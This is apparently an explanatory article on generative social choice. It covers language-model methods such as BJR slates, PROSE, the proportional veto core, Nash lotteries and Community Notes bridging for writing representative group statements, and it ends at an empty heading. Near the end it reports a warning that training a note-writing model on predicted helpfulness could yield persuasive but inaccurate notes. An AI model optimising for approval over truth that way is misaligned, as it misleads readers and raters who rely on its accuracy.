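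BJR permits this because the four opponents are one person short of the five they need. It would also permit two copies of the statement for the tax, which all four rate 0, or one statement for each side. The slate with one statement for each side has a higher total rating (54 against 45), but the algorithm doesn't choose it because it would leave the sixth supporter with a 0. If the slate had three statements, a group would need only four people, and at least one opponent would have to get a statement they rate 6. Whoever sets *k* therefore also decides how large a minority must be for the guarantee to cover it.

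### How many people one query can cover

A language model that answers a generative query has to read something about everyone in *S*, which is a problem for large populations. Fish and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee BJR if each query is limited to even slightly fewer than *n*/*k* people. Even with larger queries, the number needed can be enormous. For 1,000 people and four statements, with each query limited to 125 people, their bound is more than 500 million generative queries.

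These proofs use contrived populations in which every set of people of a given size has a statement that they like and nobody else does, so the query keeps finding these narrow statements and misses the popular ones. Real opinions have more structure, which Fish and colleagues measure with the VC dimension *d*, a standard measure of complexity from learning theory. Here *d* is the size of the largest set of people for which every subset has a statement that its members like and the others in the set don't. If *d* is finite, the algorithm can show the model a random sample of people instead of everyone. The required sample size grows in proportion to *k*⁴(*d* + log(*k*/δ)), where δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and doesn't depend on the size of the population.

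Fish and colleagues conclude that the method could scale to a national audience, but its guarantee may require large samples. If opinions vary along three dimensions, *d* can be 4. With five statements and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the formula then gives about 12,000 people per query, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. At a few hundred tokens per person, each query would need millions of tokens, but the GPT-4o model they later used could read only 128,000. Worst-case bounds are usually pessimistic, so much smaller samples may work. The trials didn't test this, since they had only 100 participants and the team could summarize each person's answers and include everyone.

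### The trial on chatbot personalization

Fish and colleagues ran the first trial in November 2023 with a grant from OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program. They asked how far chatbots should adapt their answers to individual users.

The researchers recruited 100 US residents through the survey platform Prolific, balanced by age, gender and race. Participants read background material and said whether a chatbot should personalize its answer in each of three scenarios. They then wrote answers to four questions about the trade-offs, the rules they wanted, and the arguments for and against those rules. Finally, they rated how well each of six example statements captured their full opinion, on a five-level scale ("not at all", "poorly", "somewhat", "mostly" and "perfectly"). GPT-4 had written these statements without seeing anyone's answers.

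For discriminative queries, the team gave GPT-4 a participant's written answers and example ratings and had it predict the next rating. They tested this by hiding one rating at a time. The predictions rose with the real ratings but were biased towards the middle of the scale. In about 24% of cases where a participant had answered "not at all", the average predicted rating was "somewhat" or higher. A system with this bias can overlook some of the people a statement suits least.

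The generative query was harder. Results from a single prompt changed with its wording and the order of the participants. They also depended little on *r*, and for large groups they were "milquetoast" statements meant to satisfy everyone. So the team generated several candidates for each query, using prompts that covered all the remaining people, five random people, or clusters of people with similar opinions, and picked the best with the discriminative query. Each generative query was therefore a small best-of-N selection, and any errors in the discriminative query's predictions could affect which statement it returned.

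Each of the five statements on the final slate gave a rule for personalization, a reason for it and an example. None opposed personalization altogether. Four called for privacy and data security, including limits on using chatbot data in other contexts, and said that users should control what a chatbot stores and uses to personalize its answers. The fifth said that personalization must not lead a chatbot to give inaccurate or misleading information. The team hadn't expected so much agreement, but 72 of the 100 participants had mentioned privacy, user control or both in their own words.

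To check the slate, Fish and colleagues showed it to 100 new people. They matched 20 of them to each statement in the way that gave the highest total rating, and looked at how well each person's matched statement captured their view:

| Perfectly | Mostly | Somewhat | Poorly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18% | 6% | 0% | 1% |

Ninety-three percent of participants felt mostly or perfectly represented. Nobody rated another statement on the slate higher than the one assigned to them, so requiring 20 people per statement left nobody worse off. Among the other seven participants, four didn't trust companies to respect users' privacy choices, three thought the benefits of using all the available data outweighed the privacy risks, and at least three doubted that chatbots can recognise the truth.

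This is good evidence that the slate described public opinion well, since the ratings came from real people who hadn't helped to create it. But 93% would be more impressive for a single statement, because here each person had five chances to find a good match. With five unrelated statements that each suited only 41% of people, 93% would still find at least one that suited them. Fish and colleagues take each group's clear preference for its own statement as a sign that the groups had different views. However, they had used the same ratings to form the groups, so some preference was inevitable. And because four of the five statements made the same two demands, one statement about privacy and user control might have done nearly as well. The trial had no comparison that could test this.

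### Against a plain prompt

In a later version of the study, Fish and colleagues changed the topic to abortion and used GPT-4o. They again surveyed 100 people to create the slate and another 100 to judge it. They also made a comparison slate by giving GPT-4o all the survey responses in one prompt and asking for five different beliefs that as many people as possible would agree with.

People rated their matched statement from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The average rating was 5.31 for the algorithm's slate and 5.15 for the plain prompt's. For the algorithm's slate, 84 people chose one of the top two levels and one chose a level below the midpoint, compared with 78 and three for the plain prompt's.

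The team also looked for BJR violations by testing each slate against the statements on the other. A violation would have required a group of 20 people, but the largest they found had five for the algorithm's slate and nine for the plain prompt's. The algorithm did slightly better on every measure. The single prompt did nearly as well, although it offered no guarantee and included no instruction to represent views in proportion to their popularity.

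The algorithm's slate had three statements for broadly legal abortion, one for making it illegal in most cases, and one moderate statement. This is close to the division of opinion in the first sample, where about 60% of people preferred an example statement on the pro-choice side. But the three pro-choice statements were very similar, and no statement proposed allowing abortion in the first trimester and restricting it afterwards, which about 8% of the sample preferred. The plain prompt's slate did include a similar cut-off. A slate with fewer near-duplicates would cover more positions but would no longer show how common each one is.

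The discriminative query did well in this trial. When GPT-4o predicted hidden ratings, it put pairs of differing ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time. For pairs where both ratings were of the same statement, the figure was 83.3%. This second figure matters more because a model that could only recognise popular statements would do no better than chance on those pairs.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a critique of language models in democratic discussion, argues that the models are weak at predicting people's preferences about new statements, especially on contested topics, where generative social choice would be most valuable. Abortion is a contested topic, but in that study GPT-4o had a lot of information about each participant, including several written answers and ratings of four other statements. A public consultation that collects one paragraph per person would give a model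 much less information.

### PROSE and imperfect queries

The original guarantee holds only for perfect queries. Boehmer and colleagues designed a new algorithm whose guarantee weakens gradually as the queries get worse. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on the slate's total length.

If the slate can have *B* words, a statement with *c* words needs at least *cn*/*B* supporters, where *n* is the number of people. With 80 people and 160 words, each person in effect controls two words, so a 30-word statement needs 15 supporters. A large group can have a long statement or several short ones, and a small group can have a brief one. The algorithm starts at the highest level of approval and looks for statements with enough supporters for their length. When it can't find any more, it lowers the level and searches again, so nobody has to choose the number of statements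 in advance.

The guarantee allows for four kinds of error:

- Predicted utilities can be wrong by up to β.
- The generated statement may have only a fraction γ of the greatest possible support.
- Some of those supporters may like it up to δ less than the query asked for.
- The model may overlook longer statements and find only those within a fraction μ of the permitted length. Boehmer and colleagues added this because GPT-4o often wrote less than its limit.

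With these errors, a group needs 1/(γμ) times as many members to have a valid complaint, and every member's match must fall short of the threshold by more than 2β + δ. If β and δ are both 1, γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9, a group that would have needed 20 people now needs 28, and each member's match must be more than three points below the threshold. The largest possible gap on a six-point scale is five points, so this protects people only from very bad matches.

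In practice β could easily be larger than 1, because it is the worst error for any person and statement, and even the average error in the abortion trial was 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than 2β + δ, so a better algorithm can't make up for a large β. The results in their simulations with 60 artificial people were much better than the guarantee, which is probably a better guide to the worst case than to a typical slate.

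Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard that doesn't depend on the language model's accuracy. Participants could vote on one another's statements as well as the slate, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements revealed a BJR violation. Otherwise, they could choose a representative slate from the statements people had voted on. This requires more work from participants, but it is a stronger protection than a bound that nobody can calculate for a real model.

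Boehmer and colleagues call their working version PROSE, short for Proportional Slate Engine. It uses GPT-4o for both queries and needs only some text from each person, such as a product review, with no survey or example ratings. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews, two about birth control and one about an obesity medication, and on comments from 41 people in a Polis consultation about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared it with four alternatives:

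- a version of PROSE that picks five statements of any length, as in the original approach
- grouping similar people by computer and writing one statement for each group
- one GPT-4o prompt that includes everyone's text
- one GPT-4o prompt that includes only the topic

The table shows the average score, from 1 to 6, of the statements matched to people, followed by the share of 100 test statements that revealed a violation of the length-based version of BJR.

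| Method | Birth control, even mix of ratings | Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | Obesity | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42, 19% | 3.87, 14% | 3.39, 10% | 3.54, 5% |
| Five statements | 3.05, 31% | 3.11, 34% | 3.20, 20% | 2.76, 22% |
| Grouping | 3.14, 30% | 3.28, 23% | 3.02, 17% | 2.79, 37% |
| Prompt with texts | 2.76, 65% | 3.10, 36% | 2.75, 39% | 3.06, 13% |
| Prompt with topic only | 2.58, 68% | 2.77, 41% | 3.15, 19% | 2.54, 32% |

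PROSE had the highest average and the fewest violations on all four datasets, and 14 of the 16 differences in average score were statistically significant. The five-statement slates did worse even though they were two to three times as long, partly because five statements weren't enough to cover every view. PROSE was slow, taking 31 to 65 minutes to process at most 80 people.

GPT-4o, rather than people, scored these slates. Its prompt was different from the one inside PROSE and more expensive, but the two could still share mistakes. The matching favoured the single-prompt methods, because the researchers matched people to those slates using the evaluator's own scores. Doing the same for PROSE would typically have raised its average by about 15%. But the statements used to test for violations all came from PROSE's own run, so PROSE had already had a chance to add them to its slate. The results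 are a good reason to prefer PROSE to a single prompt when nobody can run a survey, but they are weaker evidence than the smaller gains in the abortion trial, where people did the rating.

### A slate or a single statement

A single statement about abortion has to either take a position on whether it should be legal or avoid the question. The slate shows that most people in the sample wanted abortion to be broadly legal, some wanted it to be mostly illegal, and others were in between. This is more useful for understanding the public, but legislators would still have to decide what the law should be. The chatbot slate left less to decide because its five rules didn't conflict, so a developer could follow all of them at once.

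A slate also hides disagreements within each smaller group, because each statement is a compromise among that group's members. Readers can see only the disagreements between groups. In the abortion trial, the prompt for writing statements told GPT-4o that its success depended on the least satisfied person in the group. It also told the model to leave out anything the group fundamentally disagreed about, and to write as one imaginary person who never mentions that opinions vary. Blair and Larson describe the approach as egalitarian welfare inside a larger framework for proportional representation.

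*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) extends this approach to choosing simulated people instead of statements. It starts with a simulation of each person in a population and, for each prompt, selects *k* simulations whose answers represent everyone proportionally. It proves that a *k* much smaller than the population is enough for approximate representation. A chatbot could use this to present a range of views on any question without a new survey, but how well the answers represent people depends on how closely each simulation matches its person. Chooi and colleagues use generative and discriminative queries to find a single statement that no sufficiently large group would block.

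## Choosing one statement with a guarantee for minorities

A slate can protect a minority by giving it a statement of its own. When the group gets only one statement, the minority needs other protection, and Chooi and colleagues argue that systems such as the Habermas Machine don't guarantee it. The machine chooses a statement by the Schulze method, a voting rule that lets even a slight majority override everyone else, without clearly defining what finding common ground would mean. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average across their experiments, but Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee that holds for every group.

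### The proportional veto core

Their proposal uses an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) sums it up as letting any fraction of the voters veto the same fraction of the candidates. Take *n* people and *m* statements. A group *T* blocks a statement *a* if every member of *T* prefers some set of statements *S* to *a*, and

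$$\frac{|T|}{n} > 1 - \frac{|S|}{m}$$

Any statement that escapes every possible block belongs to the proportional veto core.

In the earlier example with candidates A, B and C, the fifth person couldn't have blocked A, because one person in five is too small a share of the group to veto one of three candidates. Now suppose the model writes 20 statements. A has the highest mean score and four people rank it first, but the fifth person prefers 17 other statements to it. That person can block A alone, because their share of the group, 0.2, is greater than 1 − 17/20, which is 0.15.

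*Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) gives an equivalent test that is easier to apply. A group blocks A if A and the statements that at least one member ranks below it make up a smaller share of all the statements than the group does of all the people. Here the fifth person alone blocks A, because A is among their bottom three of the 20 statements and 3/20 is less than 1/5.

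The other four can still block any statement if they all prefer the same five other statements to it. If their rankings are identical, the group statement therefore has to come from their top five.

A larger group has more blocking power only if its members object to the same statements. Suppose two of the five people each rank A 16th, which is too high for either to block it alone. If they put the same four statements below A, the count is five out of 20, or 0.25, and their combined share of 0.4 is enough to block it. If they put entirely different statements below A, the count is nine, or 0.45, and their share is too small.

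The core always contains at least one statement, and a simple procedure finds one. With 16 drafts and five participants, as in the Habermas Machine, participants take turns striking out the remaining draft they like least until each has struck out three. This leaves one draft. Suppose *k* participants could block it using a set *S* of drafts that they all prefer to it. *S* can't include the surviving draft or any of the 3*k* drafts they struck out, since they liked those less than the survivor. So *S* has at most 15 − 3*k* drafts. Blocking requires more than 16 − 3.2*k* drafts, which is impossible because 15 − 3*k* exceeds that number only when *k* is greater than five.

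When people take turns vetoing statements, the order of the turns can change which statement survives. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) avoids this with a rule called veto by consumption. Every statement starts with the same capacity, and everyone simultaneously reduces the capacity of their least favourite remaining statement at the same speed. A statement drops out when its capacity reaches zero, and the last one left wins.

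A veto would protect minorities much less in the Habermas Machine's second election, where participants rank only four statements. In a group of five, one person can't block even the statement they rank last, and two people can block a statement only if both rank it last.

### What the majority gives up

In an example from Ianovski and Kondratev, 60 people rank three options in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, and 40 people rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Most voting rules would pick *a*. The core contains only *b*, because the 40 can block *a* and everyone prefers *b* to *c*. Which result is better depends on the decision. If the options are presidents, *b* would face constant opposition from 60% of the public. If they are meeting times, *b* suits most people, while *a* would leave the hall half empty. A statement presented as common ground seems closer to the meeting example. But the protection depends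 on a sharp threshold. If the split were 67 to 33, the core would contain only *a*.

The core can also include statements that most people would replace. If there are 20 statements and four out of five people agree only that B is better than A, they can't block A. *k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) measures the worst case by placing voters and candidates as points in a space, where distance represents disagreement. With *m* candidates, the total distance from voters to a candidate in the core can be up to 2*m* − 1 times the total for the best candidate, or 31 times with 16 candidates. The best possible rule keeps this ratio to 3. The paper studies a family of rules between these extremes. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) also studies trading minority protection for majority power.

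Being in the core is therefore a minimum standard that many statements may meet. When Ianovski and Kondratev simulated five people with random rankings, the core contained an average of 44% of the candidates when there were ten and 21% when there were 100. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the core statement with the highest Borda score, which would give the majority's preferences more weight once the minority has used its veto.

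Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) define common ground differently in *Probably Approximately Consensus*. They place opinions on a line and look for the interval with the highest expected agreement. They account for how much each issue matters, but maximizing an average doesn't limit how poorly a statement can suit a particular minority.

### An unlimited supply of statements

A language model can keep writing new statements, so there is no fixed *m*. Chooi and colleagues replace a set's share of the statements with μ(*S*), the probability that the model writes a statement from that set. They also add a tolerance ε, so that a group blocks a statement only if

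$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \varepsilon$$

Without the tolerance, the core could be empty. Suppose the model writes statement 1 half the time, statement 2 a quarter of the time and so on, and everyone prefers higher-numbered statements. Whichever statement the system chose, everyone would prefer the next one and could block the choice.

With the tolerance, the statements in the core have a combined probability of at least ε. If ε is 0.1, a batch of 16 drafts has at least an 81% chance of containing one of them, and a batch of 30 has about a 95% chance.

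Identifying that draft takes much more work. The algorithm samples a large batch of statements, picks a person at random, removes that person's least favourite, and repeats until one statement remains. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, it needs on the order of log(1/(εδ))/ε² statements and about as many vetoes. With ε at 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the exact formula gives about 10,800 of each. This number doesn't depend on the population's size, but nobody can read 10,800 statements to find the worst one. Using pairwise comparisons to decide every veto would take about 58 million comparisons in total.

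Chooi and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² samples in the worst case, so no other algorithm can do much better. Their proof uses two statements, each preferred by half the population. Whether a statement is in the core then depends on which of the two the model writes slightly more often. Finding that out is like detecting a slightly biased coin, which takes about four times as many flips if the bias is halved.

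The guarantee also depends on the mix of statements the model writes. If the model writes four near-copies of A among its 20 statements, the fifth person can block only three of them, and the remaining copy may win. If the model rarely writes anything the fifth person likes, the veto removes the worst options without adding a good one. Chooi and colleagues say the mix must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a model without the later training that seems to make chatbots less politically moderate, or asking the model to write from the viewpoint of a randomly chosen member of the population.

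The proofs also assume that the algorithm is given each person's true least favourite statement, but in the Habermas Machine a reward model would have to predict it. The algorithm uses only the order of each person's predicted scores, so it doesn't matter that those scores aren't comparable between people. But small errors near the bottom of the ranking, which rarely change the result under other voting rules, can decide it here. If the model places A 17th for the fifth person instead of 18th, that person loses the veto. Bakker and colleagues reported accuracy over all pairs of statements, which doesn't show how well a reward model identifies the statements people like least.

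### Which methods found the core

Chooi and colleagues tested several methods on simulated voters. For each of six topics, they used GPT-5 mini to play 100 people with different backgrounds and political views. It wrote a statement for each of them, then ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. They ran about 40 small elections per topic, giving the voting rules only 20 voters and 20 statements each time, and checked each winner against the full set.

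The table shows the percentage of winners in the exact core, with no tolerance. Plurality counts only first choices, and instant runoff eliminates the statement with the fewest first choices in each round. In the last two rows, a language model chose from all 100 statements.

| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare | Policing | Environment | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
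| Veto by consumption | 95 | 100 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 100 | 91.7 |
| Borda | 87.5 | 85 | 95 | 97.5 | 91.7 | 83.3 |
| Schulze | 75 | 77.5 | 85 | 87.5 | 80.6 | 77.8 |
| Instant runoff | 65 | 42.5 | 75 | 75 | 69.4 | 66.7 |
| Plurality | 45 | 22.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Random statement | 58.1 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 71.7 | 72.7 | 73.8 |
| Language model | 87.5 | 70 | 67.5 | 87.5 | 86.1 | 77.8 |
| Language model given 20 voters' rankings | 50 | 35 | 77.5 | 70 | 61.1 | 58.3 |

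Veto by consumption unsurprisingly did best, since it is designed to select from the core. But it was given only a fifth of the voters and statements, so the result suggests that samples far smaller than the worst-case bound requires can be enough.

Schulze did only a little better than a random choice on most topics, though its misses were usually small. On abortion, it missed the core in a quarter of the elections, and in those cases the strongest objecting group exceeded the blocking threshold by an average of about four voters in 100. Random choice did well partly because the candidates were generated with a prompt for "bridging" statements, which aim for common ground.

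Giving the language model the rankings made its choices worse on five of the six topics, so it apparently couldn't work out a good compromise from a table of preferences. The voting rules used the same kind of information far more effectively.

Chooi and colleagues also had a language model write new statements instead of choosing existing ones. They say the new statements did better than the Schulze winners, but their averages support this on only some topics. When the model saw the 20 statements and the voters' rankings, its statements came closer to the core than Schulze's on abortion and policing, but did worse on the other four topics.

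The model did much worse when all the voters were conservative. Given only the topic of abortion, it never produced a statement in the core, compared with 50% of the time when all the voters were progressive. Adding descriptions of 20 of the conservative voters raised its success rate to 25%. A random statement from outside the election was in the core 42.5% of the time, and veto by consumption chose one that was 90% of the time. The position a model generates as a reasonable middle can therefore be a poor guide to what a particular group would accept.

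These voters were all simulated, and the same model wrote and ranked the statements. Chooi and colleagues found the same order among the voting rules in four sets of real rankings, including one from the Habermas Machine experiments. But nobody in those tests rated a statement chosen by veto, so it's unclear whether people would notice or value the extra protection.

### A fair lottery over statements

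Blair and Larson try to build fairness into the writing process. They treat writing a statement as a series of choices, each of which adds one token. Every person has a separate reward for each token, based on the log-probabilities described earlier. Each person's rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole statement's probability for that person.

Their guarantee applies to a lottery, in which the system draws a statement at random with carefully chosen probabilities. Let *uᵢ*(*x*) be the probability of statement *x* under person *i*'s model, and let *Uᵢ*(*p*) be its average over the lottery *p*. A group *T* blocks *p* if there is another lottery *p*′ for which

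$$\frac{|T|}{n}\,U_i(p') \ge U_i(p) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } T$$

and at least one member does strictly better. In other words, 40% of the people can block a lottery if they would rather have a 40% chance of running their own and otherwise get nothing. The lotteries that no group blocks form the ex-ante core.

Blair and Larson find one by maximizing the Nash objective, the product of everyone's *Uᵢ*(*p*). At the maximum, moving a little probability to any statement *x* can't increase the sum of the logarithms, so

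$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i(x)}{U_i(p)} \le n$$

This holds for every statement, so it also holds on average for any other lottery *p*′. If a group *T* could block *p*, each member's ratio *Uᵢ*(*p*′)/*Uᵢ*(*p*) would be at least *n*/|*T*|, with at least one ratio strictly larger. The group's ratios alone would then add up to more than *n*, which is impossible.

Suppose three people value only a statement for the sugar tax and two value only a statement against it. The Nash objective gives the first statement a 60% chance and the second a 40% chance, while maximizing the mean would always choose the first. The lottery gives each side a chance proportional to its size, but either result leaves at least two of the five people with a statement they don't value, so neither statement is common ground.

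Using probabilities as utilities solves one earlier problem, because probabilities have the natural zero that the product requires, but it can greatly understate how much people value a compromise. If a compromise lowers the average probability of each token from 0.5 to 0.4 over 50 tokens, its utility falls by a factor of about 70,000, though people don't usually value it that much less than their preferred wording. A lottery based on these numbers would probably alternate between individual favourites and rarely pick a compromise.

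The method also has to list every possible statement. Even with two options for each token, a 50-token statement has more than a quadrillion versions. Blair and Larson suggest choosing larger chunks of text to shorten the list, but the guarantee then covers only the statements that remain. They prove that shortening the list can lose an arbitrarily large share of the possible Nash welfare if it leaves out a statement everyone likes. They tested the lottery only on artificial preferences, with three options at each of four steps.

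### Searching for the best worst case

When the group needs a single statement, Blair and Larson use the egalitarian objective and look for the text that is most probable for the person it fits worst. They have no fairness guarantee for this case, because the search is only approximate. They try two methods:

- **Finite lookahead** examines every possible continuation a few tokens ahead, adds the first token of the best one, and repeats. This can help it avoid vague wording, since a contentious phrase may become acceptable once the text qualifies it.
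- **Beam search** keeps a few promising partial statements, extends each of them, and keeps the best of the results.

Beam search did best in the perplexity comparison described earlier, with an average of 2.87. Lookahead came second with 4.18, followed by best-of-4 selection with 6.35 and a prompted version of the Habermas Machine with 9.67. But Llama 3.1 8B both guided the searches and scored the results, which gave the search methods an advantage.

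A second experiment shows this more clearly. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, wrote statements for five questions, and both Gemma and Llama scored them. GPT-4.1 also ranked the six statements on behalf of each participant. The last column shows the worst rank a method received from any participant, averaged over the tests. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Perplexity (Gemma) | Perplexity (Llama) | Worst rank (GPT-4.1) |
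|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best-of-10 | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Best-of-5 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |

Best-of-50 came first on all three measures, so writing more drafts worked better than either search. The judge's ranking differed from the perplexity rankings for much of the rest. Lookahead was third by Gemma's perplexity and fourth by Llama's, but last according to GPT-4.1. The Habermas Machine had by far the worst perplexity, yet GPT-4.1 ranked it about level with best-of-5 and not far behind beam search. Beam search was second by Gemma's perplexity but fifth by Llama's, which suggests that the search had partly fitted the text to Gemma.

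One published statement shows how misleading the perplexity score can be. Asked whether we are living in a golden age of democracy, two of five participants clearly said yes, two said no, and the fifth thought most Western countries were doing comparatively well. The beam search statement began, "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". On this question, beam search had the best average score for the worst-fitted participant, even though that sentence contradicts two of the five. The model may have assigned the text a high probability because it was short and fluent and repeated the question's wording.

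Both the lottery's guarantee and the egalitarian search assume that a statement's probability measures how much a person would endorse it. The lottery needs the sizes of the differences between probabilities to be meaningful, while the veto core only needs the probabilities to rank the statements correctly. Blair and Larson found only a weak correlation between probability and endorsement, so their method can be unfair to the participants even when it is fair as measured by the probabilities from the models that represent them.

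## Rewards for agreement across opposed groups: Community Notes and related systems

The proportional veto core protects any group that is large enough, whoever belongs to it. Bridging systems focus on groups that usually disagree, such as the political left and right, and aim to give a statement a high score only if both sides support it. Adding up individual approval doesn't ensure this, because if 80 out of 100 people are on one side, a statement can have 80% approval with no supporters on the other. Bridging also differs from the egalitarian objective, because a statement can score well even if a few people on each side dislike it.

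### Three scores for groups

In 2024, a peacebuilding project looked for common ground between Israelis and Palestinians. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe the two bridging scores it used. The simpler one is the lowest approval in any group. If *a*(*s*, *G*) is the share of group *G* that agrees with statement *s*, the score is

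$$a_{\min}(s) = \min_{G}\, a(s,G)$$

Polis, the opinion-mapping platform, multiplies the groups' approval rates instead, with a small correction for groups that have cast few votes:

$$a_{\text{prod}}(s) = \prod_{G} a(s,G)$$

The project's other score comes from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). The system predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as

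$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the general tendency to give high ratings, and *i_u* is how generous this user is compared with others. The factors *f_u* and *f_n* place the user and the note on the main line of disagreement, which runs roughly from left to right. Their product is positive when the user and the note are on the same side. The note intercept, *i_n*, is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and it is used as the note's score. The system learns all these numbers from the ratings, so nobody has to label users by party.

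Suppose 80 raters have a factor of −1 and 20 have a factor of +1. If we leave out μ, the user intercepts and the penalties described below, predicted approval is *i_n* − *f_n* on the larger side and *i_n* + *f_n* on the smaller side. The note's intercept, *i_n*, is then the unweighted average of the two sides' approval rates, regardless of each side's size.

| Note | Side of 80 | Side of 20 | Everyone | Lowest | Product | Intercept |
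|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | **82%** | 10% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 90% | 40% | 80% | 40% | 0.36 | **0.65** |
| 3 | 70% | 55% | 67% | 55% | **0.385** | 0.625 |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | 60% | **60%** | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Note 1 has the highest overall approval, but almost nobody on the smaller side likes it, and it ranks last on all three group scores. The three scores do not all rank the same note first. The intercept penalises one-sided approval the least, because high approval on one side can make up for low approval on the other. Community Notes limits this by also requiring the note's own factor to be between −0.5 and 0.5.

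Konya and colleagues point out a different weakness in the lowest-approval score: when there are many demographic groups, a wrong prediction for just one can eliminate a good statement. The project therefore kept statements that did well on either score. A language model turned them into clearer collective statements, which the participants then voted on. Every final statement had the support of at least 84% of each side. However, the participants were all peacebuilders, so they were probably easier to bring together than the two populations as a whole.

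### How the intercept works in practice

Community Notes originally used majority rule. It switched to bridging in March 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). The current version, described in *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), chooses the intercepts and factors in its formula to minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times each squared intercept and 0.03 times each squared factor.

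The model penalizes factors less than intercepts, so it attributes approval to viewpoint where it can. If all of a note's ratings came from people with a factor of +1, the model would attribute five sixths of their approval to the note's factor and one sixth to its intercept.

To appear on a post, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and has to pass several other checks. The penalty works like adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. With *k* real ratings that average *r̄* after adjusting for the raters and their viewpoints, the score is

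$$i_n = \bar r \cdot \frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

A note with 10 ratings therefore needs an adjusted average of 0.76, and a note with 100 ratings needs 0.44. This makes it harder for a few early ratings to get a note published, but it also means a supporting rating can lower a note's score. If 10 adjusted ratings average 0.77, the score is 0.406 and the note passes. If an eleventh person likes the note slightly more than expected, with an adjusted rating of 0.1, the score falls to 0.391 and the note fails.

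Laprevotte found 178,783 notes that had a high enough average but too few ratings. They made up a third of the unpublished notes that met every other core requirement.

The formula also models only one line of disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) refits the model to 212.9 million ratings and finds a second line, which helps predict ratings even on topics excluded from the fit. A note can therefore have support on both sides of the first line while splitting people along the second.

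### Supernotes

On roughly nine in ten posts with a proposed note, no note gets enough support to appear. De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, suggest that many of these notes are one-sided or contain only part of the context, and that a language model could merge them into something better. Their system has four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes 100 candidates for a post, using different selections of the existing notes.
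2. A personalized helpfulness model predicts how each member of a jury would rate each candidate. The jury is a random sample of Community Notes raters, so it includes people with different viewpoints.
3. The Community Notes formula converts the predicted ratings into an intercept for each candidate.
4. The system discards candidates that are biased, speculative or too long, or that contain broken or new links. It keeps the remaining candidate with the highest intercept.

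De and colleagues developed the helpfulness model, a neural network, using 2.1 million real ratings. Its inputs are the text of the post and the note, plus two numbers for the rater, their intercept and factor. It therefore makes the same prediction for any two raters with the same intercept and factor, whereas DeepMind's reward models use a paragraph of each participant's own writing.

For each juror, the model predicts the probability of each of the three ratings, and the system draws one at random according to those probabilities. When De and colleagues used the most likely rating instead, the jury gave too many "helpful" ratings, and the average error in the notes' scores was 0.16 instead of 0.09. On posts outside the training data, the jury identified the best existing note 70% of the time, but only 49% when there were more than three to choose from.

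In the human test, 42 US adults, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts without knowing which was which. They preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time (95% interval 71% to 79%). On the scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.76 for Supernotes and 0.58 for the existing notes. In a second test, 20 people preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time (57% to 66%), so part of the gain came from selecting the right candidate and not just from merging notes.

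But the Supernotes were compared with notes that didn't yet have enough support to appear. De and colleagues also tested only posts where the model predicted that the Supernote would score above 0.40, yet participants' ratings gave Supernotes an average intercept of just 0.32, versus 0.24 for the existing notes. The 0.32 may be too low, because each Supernote received only about five ratings, which lowers its score. The predictions may also have been too high, since the highest of 100 predicted scores is likely to be an overestimate.

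### Training on community feedback

Supernotes uses predicted ratings only to choose among finished drafts. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose using predicted ratings to train the language model that writes the notes, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). Several of them work on Community Notes at X.

A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft. The Community Notes formula would then combine these predictions into an expected intercept, which would serve as the training reward. People would still rate every finished note and decide which ones appear.

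Li and colleagues warn that this reward could produce persuasive but inaccurate notes, because it measures whether people find a note helpful, not whether it is true. It could also teach the model a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. The number of AI-written notes might overwhelm raters, and human writers might lose interest.

To avoid blandness, they suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or a different line of research. That wouldn't make the notes more accurate. To improve accuracy, they suggest helping the raters, for example by having one AI system criticize a note while another defends it.

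### A field test on X

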